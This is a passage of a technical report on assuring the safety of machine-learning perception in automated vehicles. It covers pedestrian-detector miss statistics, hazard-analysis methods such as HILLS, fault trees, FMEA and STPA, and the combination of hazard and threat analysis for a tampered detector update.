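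The other group is construction workers. The anomaly check raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. For the businesswoman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the misses that the check added, probably because the check had learned what is normal from three figures in ordinary clothes. The effect could be worse in operation, because SMIRK never re-evaluates an object after the check rejects it. If that object is a construction worker, the car won't brake for them, however clear the later images are.

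For the system tests, Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian type, speed, direction and distance, and selected 25 that cover every pair of values. They added 13 scenarios with simple shapes and ran all 38 again with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian every time, including in the scenarios with the construction worker, and never braked for a shape.

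In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it still hit the pedestrian twice. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had barely slowed when it hit. Both count as passes because the system requirement is only that braking starts. The number of tests is also small. A system that failed to brake in one encounter in twenty would still have about an 8% chance of passing 50 tests in a row.

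### From one image to a whole approach

As with the stop signs, a limit on single images such as SMIRK's 7% means little until engineers know whether misses in different frames are independent. If they are, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame with probability p misses the pedestrian in all n frames with probability pⁿ. At SMIRK's ten frames per second, five frames last half a second, and the probability of missing the pedestrian in all five is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000.

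Now suppose that after a miss the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. Its miss rate over all frames can still be 7%, but the probability of missing all five is now 0.07 × 0.9⁴ = 0.046, or about one in 22. The two detectors have the same score on single images, but the one whose misses persist is about 27,000 times more likely to miss a pedestrian for half a second.

SMIRK's misses cluster. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians, or 0.14%. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. This clustering makes the limit on sequences a better guide to safety than the limits on single images, and makes the unexplained change from 1% to 3% more serious.

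*The missing link* extends this kind of calculation all the way to the risk of a crash. Salay and colleagues pair each dangerous driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. In their worked example, an automated car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, which it detects by lidar (laser ranging) ten times a second. The calculation has five steps:

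1. From physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, leads to a crash.
2. The car's tracking software remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses, in an approach of at most 55 frames.
3. On a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. To allow for chance, they used the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals, which are 6.7% and 11%.
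4. If the misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more in 55 frames is then at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones.
5. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, this gives at most about one dangerous approach in 10,000.

Salay and colleagues assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, or once every 500 metres. On that assumption, their result means at most one crash per 5,000 kilometres. That would be a very poor safety record, but it is an upper limit because they treated every approach as the longest possible and every sequence with 14 misses as a crash.

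Nearly 90% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The limit for these scenes is high because only 67 crowded frames were tested. If the team collected as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the miss rate stayed the same, the calculated risk would fall by almost 90% without any change to the model. With this method, a team can derive a specific data requirement from a crash rate, which it can't do with SMIRK's borrowed figures.

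Its weak point is again the assumption of independence, which Salay and colleagues consider reasonable for errors caused by rain, because rain disturbs each frame differently. The assumption fails for a car with an unusual shape or a reflective surface, because the feature that makes the detector miss the car in one frame is still present in the next. Suppose the detector misses one stopped car in a thousand in every frame. Its miss rate on single frames would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the limit on dangerous approaches would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Salay and colleagues therefore propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

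The case study builds on a proposal by Czarnecki and Salay (2019). *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* argues that requirements on perception should limit uncertainty separately for each driving situation, according to the crash risk. A single figure such as SMIRK's 7% applies equally to a pedestrian at the edge of the image 15 metres away and one in plain view at 50 metres.

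### Deriving requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

According to ISO, uses of AI in vehicles are too varied and change too quickly for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements for all of them, so it offers a method for deriving requirements instead. The method covers only the AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* explains that engineers assess any conventional pre-processing code under ISO 26262, even when that code is inside the AI system.

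*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI module decides whether the car is on a suitable road. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road next to the motorway and the module wrongly locates it on the motorway. The function then offers to steer, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

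This hazard would be easy to overlook. Abbaspour and colleagues rate it S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so it needs no ASIL and ordinary good practice (QM) is enough. But that rating covers only malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, a hazard that can injure people and that not everyone can control needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. For the example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high. They start from a system requirement to confirm the car's location by several different kinds of sensing, and derive requirements on the module from four sources:

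| Source | Example of a derived requirement |
|---|---|
| Desired properties, such as robustness and reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Safety analysis of the system | If confidence falls below 0.80, request a driver alert and controlled slowing within 100 milliseconds |
| Known weaknesses of the AI | Check the camera and GPS calibration every ten minutes |
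| Measures inside and outside the car | Combine GPS, camera and radar; update the map every 24 hours |

The final list has nine measurable requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and its figures are hard to reconcile. The module calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, but the same requirement permits only one.

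The link between the module's requirement and the vehicle-level target is also incomplete. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres for the vehicle. The module's requirement allows one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. That is strict enough only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. This may be true, since most false classifications might happen where the driver hasn't switched the function on, but someone has to show it.

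Abbaspour and colleagues propose to close this gap by testing the system across many scenarios, comparing the remaining risk with the target, and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This approach is sensible but requires a lot of testing. Using driving alone, a team would need about three million kilometres without a single event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one event per million kilometres, and it might have to start again after each change. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, which needs its own justification.

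A derived requirement can also create a new hazard. One of the nine requires the car to slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than three metres within 30 seconds. On a motorway, that could cause a rear-end collision, as ghost braking can. Requirements that change how the car behaves must therefore go back to the vehicle-level hazard analysis before anyone implements them.

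### Assumptions at the top of the chain

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as error rates. Those two standards do not provide such a breakdown for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request.

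SMIRK's safety case has the same dependence, because it explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated to the ML component are correct. Borg and colleagues support the assumption with a hazard workshop and a formal inspection of the requirements document by reviewers from the partner organisations. These checks are reasonable, but if the participants overlook a hazard, the car can still be dangerous even when every later step is done correctly. For example, the detector is required to identify a pedestrian only after the radar reports an object on a collision course. If the radar misses the pedestrian, the detector never receives the image, and the ML component has still met all its requirements.

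SMIRK's miss rates also apply only when nobody is trying to defeat the system, because they are averages over images that the simulator produced without interference. An attacker would look for the inputs that the detector handles worst, so these averages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed. Similarly, one of the data requirements is that labels be correct, but none requires the team to protect the dataset against tampering.

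## From a fault in the data or model up to a system hazard

If an auditor finds that some of SMIRK's labels are wrong, the traceability matrix shows which ML requirements are in doubt, but not whether anyone could get hurt. Wrong labels are dangerous only if the model learns something false from them, this causes errors in situations that arise in use, and nothing else in the product corrects those errors in time.

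To trace a risk upward, an analyst starts from a weakness in the data or model, identifies the system hazard it could cause, and lists the barriers in between. A barrier is anything that can stop an error from spreading, such as a label check, a second sensor or an attentive driver. The analyst also needs to identify the triggering conditions, which are the circumstances in which the weakness causes an error. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives glare, bad weather and unusual road users as examples.

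In SMIRK, a narrow range of clothing in the training data can lead in only a few steps to a missed construction worker. Once the anomaly check rejects a correct detection, the driver is the only barrier left.

### HILLS: a hazard study on three levels

Chemical engineers have searched for such paths since the 1970s with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of experts divides a plant into nodes, each with one function, and lists each node's attributes, such as flow. The team then combines each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of" to find possible deviations, such as "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm it could do and how to prevent that harm.

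Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapt this method to products with trained models and call the result HILLS. Their example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. Its camera images go to YOLO, a neural network that detects and locates objects, and other software uses the result to plan a path. The team analyses the vehicle on three levels:

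| Level | What the team examines | Nodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The functions of the whole vehicle | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| ML lifecycle | The data and human work behind the model | Data collection; labelling; preprocessing; choice of training settings; deployment; localisation |
| Inner ML | The parts of the neural network | Feature extraction; object detection |

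In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In larger networks, such as YOLO, the team groups layers into functional blocks.

HILLS gives some of the old guide words new meanings. "Less" referred to too little water or additive in a chemical plant, and now refers to too little data. "Part of" now means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). They use "perturbed" to identify data poisoning, which HILLS records as a threat.

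A problem at either of the two lower levels is a "latent hazard". It can't lead directly to an accident because no hardware acts at those levels, so the team can't judge its severity until they connect it to a vehicle hazard.

The team starts at the system level and works down. Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at higher levels, so the team may stop before the inner-ML level if it has already dealt with every hazard. This assumption won't always hold, since correcting a thousand labels may be cheaper than fitting a second sensor.

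### From wrong labels to an erratic trajectory

One path through the underwater vehicle has four steps:

1. At the labelling node, the guide word "wrong" gives the deviation "wrong label". The cause is human error.
2. A network trained on these labels makes less accurate predictions. HILLS records "low prediction accuracy" as a latent hazard.
3. During a docking run, the network misclassifies an object.
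4. The path planner relies on the wrong result, and the vehicle moves into an unsafe area. This is the system hazard "erratic trajectory".

Qi and colleagues don't describe the whole path from fault to hazard. The extracts they print from the system-level analysis list only missing or corrupted sensor data as causes of an erratic trajectory. Elsewhere they add the step missing from these extracts, naming misclassification as a possible cause of crashes and of failures to turn away from obstacles.

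HILLS lists mitigations at each level, but only some of them are barriers on this path. A sanity check can find wrong labels before training. Requiring a minimum reliability for critical objects can keep a poor model out of the vehicle, unless the test labels contain the same mistake. A camera health monitor doesn't help because the camera is working. Keeping a safe distance when the network is uncertain may not help either, because a network trained on consistently wrong labels can be wrong with high confidence. The strongest barrier is probably the acoustic guidance system, because it doesn't depend on the images or their labels.

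Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guide words. "No action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level share the word "no", so the team should check whether they are causally related. This rule is misleading for wrong labels. In the printed extracts, "wrong" occurs at the system level only in "wrong value", where the hazard is loss of communication. The deviations that lead to an erratic trajectory are "no action" and "part of action". A team that relied on matching words would therefore link wrong labels to a communication fault and miss the erratic trajectory. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their rule works only when experts use identical ones. In practice, someone who knows how the vehicle works has to make the link.

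### Putting numbers on the path

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it influences. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events that point to it. Qi and colleagues sketch such a network for security threats, with illustrative probabilities. They leave out the system level because its concepts are hard to express as variables, so their network can't give the probability of a system hazard.

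The following small network includes the system level. All of its numbers are invented, and they apply to one docking run:

- **Lifecycle level:** The probability that annotators mislabel a whole type of obstacle is 0.20. A label check catches 90% of such mistakes, so wrong labels reach training with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.
- **Inner-ML level:** The network misclassifies an obstacle with probability 0.30 if the labels were wrong and 0.02 if they were right.
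- **System level:** After a misclassification, the trajectory becomes erratic with probability 0.05 if the vehicle has acoustic guidance and 0.60 if it doesn't. Without a misclassification, the probability is 0.001, from other causes such as currents.

With both barriers in place, the probability of a misclassification is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0256. The probability of an erratic trajectory is then 0.0256 × 0.05 + 0.9744 × 0.001 = 0.0023. Removing barriers changes the result as follows:

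| Barriers in place | Misclassification | Erratic trajectory | About one run in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label check and acoustic guidance | 0.0256 | 0.0023 | 440 |
| Acoustic guidance only | 0.076 | 0.0047 | 210 |
| Label check only | 0.0256 | 0.0163 | 61 |
| Neither | 0.076 | 0.0465 | 21 |

The hazard is about twice as likely without the label check and seven times as likely without acoustic guidance. The label check matters less because it protects against only one cause of misclassification. With the check in place, more than three quarters of misclassifications occur despite correct labels.

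The rate of one run in 440 is an average across possible vehicles. Any actual vehicle's network was trained on either correct or incorrect labels, so about one run in 500 fails if the labels were correct, or one in 64 if they were incorrect, until someone retrains the network. Engineers can also use the calculation in reverse to estimate whether the labels were incorrect. After one erratic trajectory with both barriers in place, that probability rises from 2% to 14%, which may justify inspecting the labels again.

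### Fault trees with performance deficiencies

In fault tree analysis, engineers start from the hazard and work down to its causes through AND and OR gates. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the causes' probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate with causes A and B is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)). Carlson (2024), in *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, proposes calculating hazard probabilities this way, taking the probabilities at the bottom of the tree from performance data.

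A conventional fault tree covers broken parts and faulty software, but not a detector that works as built and still misses a pedestrian in low sun. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) describes an extension used at Siemens, the component fault and deficiency tree. Each component has its own small tree, and engineers connect the trees in the same way that the components are connected. Besides failures, a tree can include deficiencies, each of which combines a weakness with the condition that triggers it.

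Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes for obstacles, using ultrasonic sensors and a YOLO pedestrian detector. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. Engineers derive minimal cut sets from the tree, which are the smallest combinations of failures and deficiencies that can cause a hazard. If a missed pedestrian in low sun were a cut set by itself, the rover would have no barrier to keep it from causing a collision. The analysis was qualitative because in 2023 Zeller had no method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies.

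Fault trees also have trouble with causes that influence each other. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) uses invented data to model the same perception system as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network. The system has two sensors and rarely misses an object unless both do. In the fault tree, it misses objects only in dense traffic, so an engineer might conclude that keeping the car out of dense traffic would eliminate misses. In the network, dense traffic affects one sensor and also makes the object more likely to be hidden from the other, and the gates are probabilistic. Removing dense traffic there lowers the probability of a miss by a factor of 3.59, but not to zero.

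Their other example shows how a common cause can lead engineers to a harmful countermeasure. A camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects overall but, by the probabilities they give, only 4.8% in bright scenes. The rate is lower there because bright scenes are mostly sunny, and the detector does better in sunshine than in rain or snow at any brightness. If all scenes were bright and the weather stayed as it is, the detector would miss 5.9%. Engineers who saw only the lower rate in bright scenes might add software that brightens the images, but Gansch and colleagues calculate that this would raise the overall miss rate to 5.66%, while shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

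### Failure modes of the development process

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists what could go wrong with each part of a product or step of a process. The team rates each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert et al., 2025) applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to model development, which it divides into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback. For example, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season. The analysis suits faults in the data because it covers the work that produces them. It is less suited to combinations of faults, since the team considers one failure at a time. Multiplying the ratings for severity, frequency and detection can also hide a dangerous fault, because one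 rated 9, 2 and 4 scores 72, the same as one rated 3, 6 and 4.

A severity rating makes sense only if the team knows which hazard the fault can cause. The 2025 version of the ML FMEA began with data requests. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), puts a "Step Zero" first, in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the entire system. It also adds a step for producing the labels, and it introduces new rating criteria because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

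### Unsafe control without a failed part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and looks for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen.

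STPA suits accidents like the Tempe crash, where Uber's software suppressed braking for one second by design. STPA routinely checks for braking that comes too late, whereas an FMEA that lists only broken parts would miss this delay.

Ordinary STPA is limited for trained models because it treats the whole model as a single controller with unknown contents. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the parts of an end-to-end driving model and to the model's development. It presents fourteen unsafe control actions for a motorway driving function, nine of which occur while engineers design scenes, prepare data or train the model. One is training that leaves the model poor at detecting small debris, so the car may fail to keep its lane or a safe distance. The paper traces this hazard to causes that include too few examples and poor labels for small objects, and derives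 a requirement for a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard.

The analysis can be extensive, but it can be worth the effort. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA to find triggering conditions and produced 103 scenarios. Only 55 of them could involve a triggering condition, and many of the others were hardware or network faults. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

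### Which method to use

| Method | Starting point | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILLS | Deviations at three levels | Problems in data, labels and network settings | Links between levels |
| Component fault and deficiency tree | A system hazard | Missing barriers; combinations of failures and weaknesses | Causes that influence each other |
| FMEA of the development process | Steps in developing the model | Mistakes in collecting and labelling data | Combinations of faults |
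| STPA | Losses and control actions | Unsafe behaviour with no failed part | Causes inside the model, unless the team extends the method |

Published comparisons give limited help in choosing a hazard analysis method. Kou and colleagues rate fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP as weak for learning-based systems, STPA as moderate and their own method as strong, but these ratings are their own judgement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which deals with people losing control of AI systems, also recommends STPA, combined with two other methods, because FMEA lists the failures of individual components and HAZOP assumes a clear design intent for each node, while the risk comes from interactions. This recommendation also rests on an argument about suitability. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) compares the methods on an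 automatic emergency brake, but uses a framework designed to explain why people adopt a technology.

A stronger test would be to give several teams the same trained model, assign each team a different method, and compare the hazards they find with those that later turn up in operation. Until someone does this, it makes sense to combine methods with different starting points. For example, a team could use STPA to find the vehicle's hazards, FMEA to find weaknesses in the data, and a fault tree to check the barriers between the two.

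### Guessed probabilities and overlooked hazards

One objection is that experts guess the probabilities, and a wrong guess can lead a team to spend money on the wrong barrier. In the docking example, acoustic guidance looks far more valuable than the label check when it fails to correct 5% of misclassifications. If it failed to correct 20%, the two barriers would be equally valuable, since removing either would make the hazard about 2.7 times as likely. At 25%, the label check would be more valuable.

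Gansch and colleagues accept that experts' probabilities are prone to bias, and they want experts to draw the diagram but the numbers to come from data. Engineers could collect much of this data for the docking network. They could estimate the rate of wrong labels by inspecting a random sample, and the effect of wrong labels by deliberately corrupting some, retraining the network and measuring its errors. They can also check the diagram by injecting errors into a simulated system to test the experts' assumptions about how failures spread, as Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) do in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report from work on a driverless regional train that engineers can't always determine how a weakness in the AI affects system safety, so experts still have to use their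 judgement to set the thresholds.

None of these methods can prove that a team has found every hazard. Zeller and Schnitzer work from a list of known AI safety concerns, but they don't claim it is complete and advise teams to extend it. The usual argument for a systematic method is that an unstructured search would miss more. That is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't show how many hazards it misses. The analysis can also come too early to find some hazards. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes a railway process in which engineers analyse failures and deficiencies when they specify the system and its architecture, before there is a trained model. They can't know then that a detector will do badly at detecting construction workers, so they have to reopen the analysis when tests reveal it.

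There are also few case studies, and most are small. Qi and colleagues cover only the perception part of one underwater vehicle, and Zeller's rover is a demonstration. The driverless train is a more demanding case, from a three-year project with 16 partners and a €23 million budget. Zeller and Schnitzer found usable methods for many of the concerns on their list, including wrong labels. They could not show that the project had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real training data, or with unreliable performance in rare situations. Where such a weakness remains, the train's safety depends on barriers outside the model.

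## Combining hazard analysis with threat analysis

Fault trees and Bayesian networks can estimate how often the barriers outside a model fail by chance, but an attacker would target the barrier that is easiest to remove. Engineers therefore need both a hazard analysis (HARA) and a threat analysis (TARA), and each needs results from the other.

### The two analyses side by side

A TARA under ISO/SAE 21434 has seven activities. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) illustrates the first few with the messages that control a car's brakes. Analysts identify the assets, such as these messages, and the property each must keep, such as integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the messages without permission. They identify threat scenarios, such as forged messages on the car's internal network, and rate the impact of the resulting damage, such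 as a collision after full braking at high speed. They then work out the attack paths, rate the feasibility of each, and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, they decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

| Question | HARA | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| What do analysts examine? | Functions of the vehicle | Assets and the properties they must keep |
| What could go wrong? | Malfunctions, paired with driving situations | Threat scenarios and the damage they lead to |
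| How bad would it be? | Severity, S0 to S3 | Impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe |
| How could it happen? | Left to later analyses, such as fault trees | Attack paths |
| What takes the place of likelihood? | Exposure, E0 to E4 | Attack feasibility, from very low to high |
| Can people avert the harm? | Controllability, C0 to C3 | No separate rating |
| What comes out? | An ASIL and a safety goal | A risk value, a decision and, where needed, a cybersecurity goal |

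The HARA already lists what happens when the car brakes without cause, so analysts can use it to identify the damage an attack could do. The TARA adds new causes of the same hazards, such as a forged message.

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie et al., 2021) describes how to organise this exchange. Security experts pick out the damage scenarios that seem relevant to safety and compare them with the safety experts' list of hazardous events. When a scenario matches an event, the HARA's catalogue of driving situations makes the scenario more precise. Some scenarios, such as the theft of a driver's location history, have no match because they involve no safety hazard. But if an unmatched scenario could injure someone, the HARA has a gap and the team should reopen it. Wolschke and colleagues also link each planned test attack to the safety goal it could violate, and they ask for a written justification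 for any known threat that no attack covers.

### Why severity carries across but likelihood does not

A rear-end collision injures people in the same way whether a software fault or an attacker made the car brake. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain, ISO/SAE 21434 therefore requires teams to derive the safety impact from ISO 26262. A hazard rated S3 has a "severe" safety impact.

The severity rating from the HARA is only a minimum, because ISO 26262's scale ends at S3, while EVITA, an older method for analysing attacks on cars, has a higher class for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. The higher class matters for connected cars because an attacker might trigger the same failure across a whole fleet. EVITA also includes controllability, but a controllability rating from the HARA remains valid only if the attacker does not interfere with the driver's warnings and controls.

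Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a chance failure from experience, but this doesn't work for attacks because attackers choose when to act. Ghost braking gets a lower ASIL if other vehicles rarely follow closely. But an attacker who can trigger the braking will wait until a lorry is close behind, so the rarity of close following offers no protection.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Once an attack works, other people can copy it.

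### Rating the feasibility of an attack

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the method for rating feasibility open and gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026) compare in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The most detailed one adds up points for what an attacker needs:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
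| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The simplest method rates feasibility only by where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, and one that needs physical access rates very low. The remaining method multiplies a constant by four scores from a common system for rating software vulnerabilities, but it also rates every physical attack very low. Even with the values most favourable to the attacker, the score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give a key that anyone can read through an open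 debugging port the same rating as a key inside a specially protected chip.

The points method can tell these two apart, but it depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Breier and Hou cite industry experts who found its results inconsistent, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. For machine learning, one number may not be enough to describe even the attacker's effort. *RMF* (2024) tests an attack on a network trained on German street signs and reports the extent of the damage separately from several measures of effort.

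A feasibility rating measures the effort an attack takes. How often people will make that effort also depends on what they gain, so the rating alone doesn't give a probability that can be multiplied with the failure rates in a fault tree. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warns that a similar formula, used to protect American infrastructure from terrorists, can misdirect spending.

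One reason is that attackers respond to defences. Suppose there are two ways to break into a car's update system, one that works in 80% of attempts and one that works in 70%, and the team assumes that attackers use each half the time. The average success rate is then 75%. If attackers still tried the easier route half the time after it was closed, the rate would fall to 0.5 × 70% = 35%. But if they switch to the other route, it falls only to 70%.

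A fault tree is still useful if engineers assume the attack has succeeded and calculate what happens next. In the docking example, acoustic guidance would correct most of the misclassifications an attacker causes, unless the attacker can jam the acoustic signal too.

### A tampered model update

Suppose a carmaker fits an emergency brake like SMIRK to ordinary cars and updates the detector over the mobile network. In the HARA, the carmaker has already identified two hazards, ghost braking at ASIL D and a missed pedestrian at ASIL B. Both can kill, so the TARA starts with an impact rating of severe.

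The asset is the installed detector, together with the thresholds of its anomaly check. The threat scenario is that someone replaces the approved version with another. The team finds four attack paths:

1. Edit the threshold file, if the manufacturer's digital signature covers only the model.
2. Install an old model that has a valid signature and a known weakness.
3. Disturb the car's processor with an electromagnetic pulse at the moment it checks the signature, so that it accepts an altered model.
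4. Steal the manufacturer's signing key.

The first two need little skill, and the team should close them before paying for tests of the pulse attack. Published attacks suggest the same priority. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks on car components. Seven involved an update, debugging, programming, boot or diagnostic mechanism, while only four included an attack on the cryptography.

The pulse attack shows how much the rating depends on the attacker. Breier and Hou give the points below for a processor without special protection. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the standard's example scale of risk values, on which a severe impact with high feasibility gets the maximum of 5.

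| Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person to develop the attack, on their own car | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Someone who copies it, on their own car | 11 | High | 5 |
| Someone who copies it, in a workshop | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Someone who copies it, on a stranger's car | 21 | Low | 3 |

Publishing the attack raises the rating from very low to high, even though the car hasn't changed. Breier and Hou therefore advise teams to assume that the attacker is copying a known method, and to consider whoever has the widest access and could cause the damage. Here that is the owner. An owner annoyed by false alarms might install a model that rarely brakes, which puts pedestrians at risk. The risk value is then 5.

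The TARA adds a new cause for both hazards in the HARA, so the safety team has to check whether its existing measures cover it. An ordinary checksum detects a file damaged in transmission, but an attacker can calculate a new checksum for an altered file. A digital signature detects both accidental damage and deliberate changes, as long as the signing key stays secret and the signature check works. Developing that check to ASIL D is not enough to protect it from the pulse attack. Researchers have disrupted ASIL D processors that run every instruction twice and compare the results.

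A signature also has a limit that matters more to the safety team. It shows who approved a model but not whether the model works with this car's camera and thresholds. The two teams could agree on this requirement:

*The car activates a detector only if the manufacturer has signed the model and its thresholds together, the version is no older than the installed one, and this combination has passed the system tests for this type of car. If a new version fails any check, the car keeps the installed one. If the installed version fails its check when the car starts, the car switches the emergency brake off and warns the driver.*

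The requirement inherits ASIL D from ghost braking, and that rating determines how rigorously engineers develop and review the check. The TARA adds the need for attack-test evidence. Because the impact is severe and other protections depend on the check, Breier and Hou would require results from pulse attacks on production-representative hardware rather than a supplier's summary.

The requirement blocks the first two paths and specifies what the team has to test for the third. It does not protect against a stolen signing key, so the manufacturer has to prevent key theft internally. It also does not stop data poisoning, because the manufacturer would sign the poisoned model itself.

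### What falls between separate analyses

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and older security practice did not cover trained models. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) wrote that existing frameworks did not extend naturally to the vulnerabilities of machine learning. In *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a presentation from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, von Twickel (2023) still listed the main automotive safety and security standards as largely lacking AI-specific content.

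A weakness can therefore get through both analyses. SMIRK often misses pedestrians at the edge of the image. A safety team might accept this because such images are rare, and a security team might find that every key and message is protected. Neither team would have asked whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, for example with an adversarial perturbation, which doesn't require breaking into the system.

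Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) propose to close the gap from the security side. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, they add eight types of AI asset to the usual list, including datasets, model parameters and validation results. They also trace how control over one asset gives weaker control over another. For example, someone who can change the training data at will can influence the model, but can't set its parameters directly.

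Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, instead run a HARA and a TARA in parallel on the same camera system. They start from five known weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor robustness, and rate each one as a hazard and as a threat. They acknowledge the ratings are their own judgement. They list model updates as an asset but don't analyse them, because the five weaknesses don't directly affect updates. A tampered update would need a separate analysis.

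Standards are beginning to address this gap. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, a trade-press report, the January 2026 European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI throughout its lifecycle, including protection against data poisoning. It applies to AI systems generally, so a carmaker still has to connect the standard's requirements to the hazards of a particular car.

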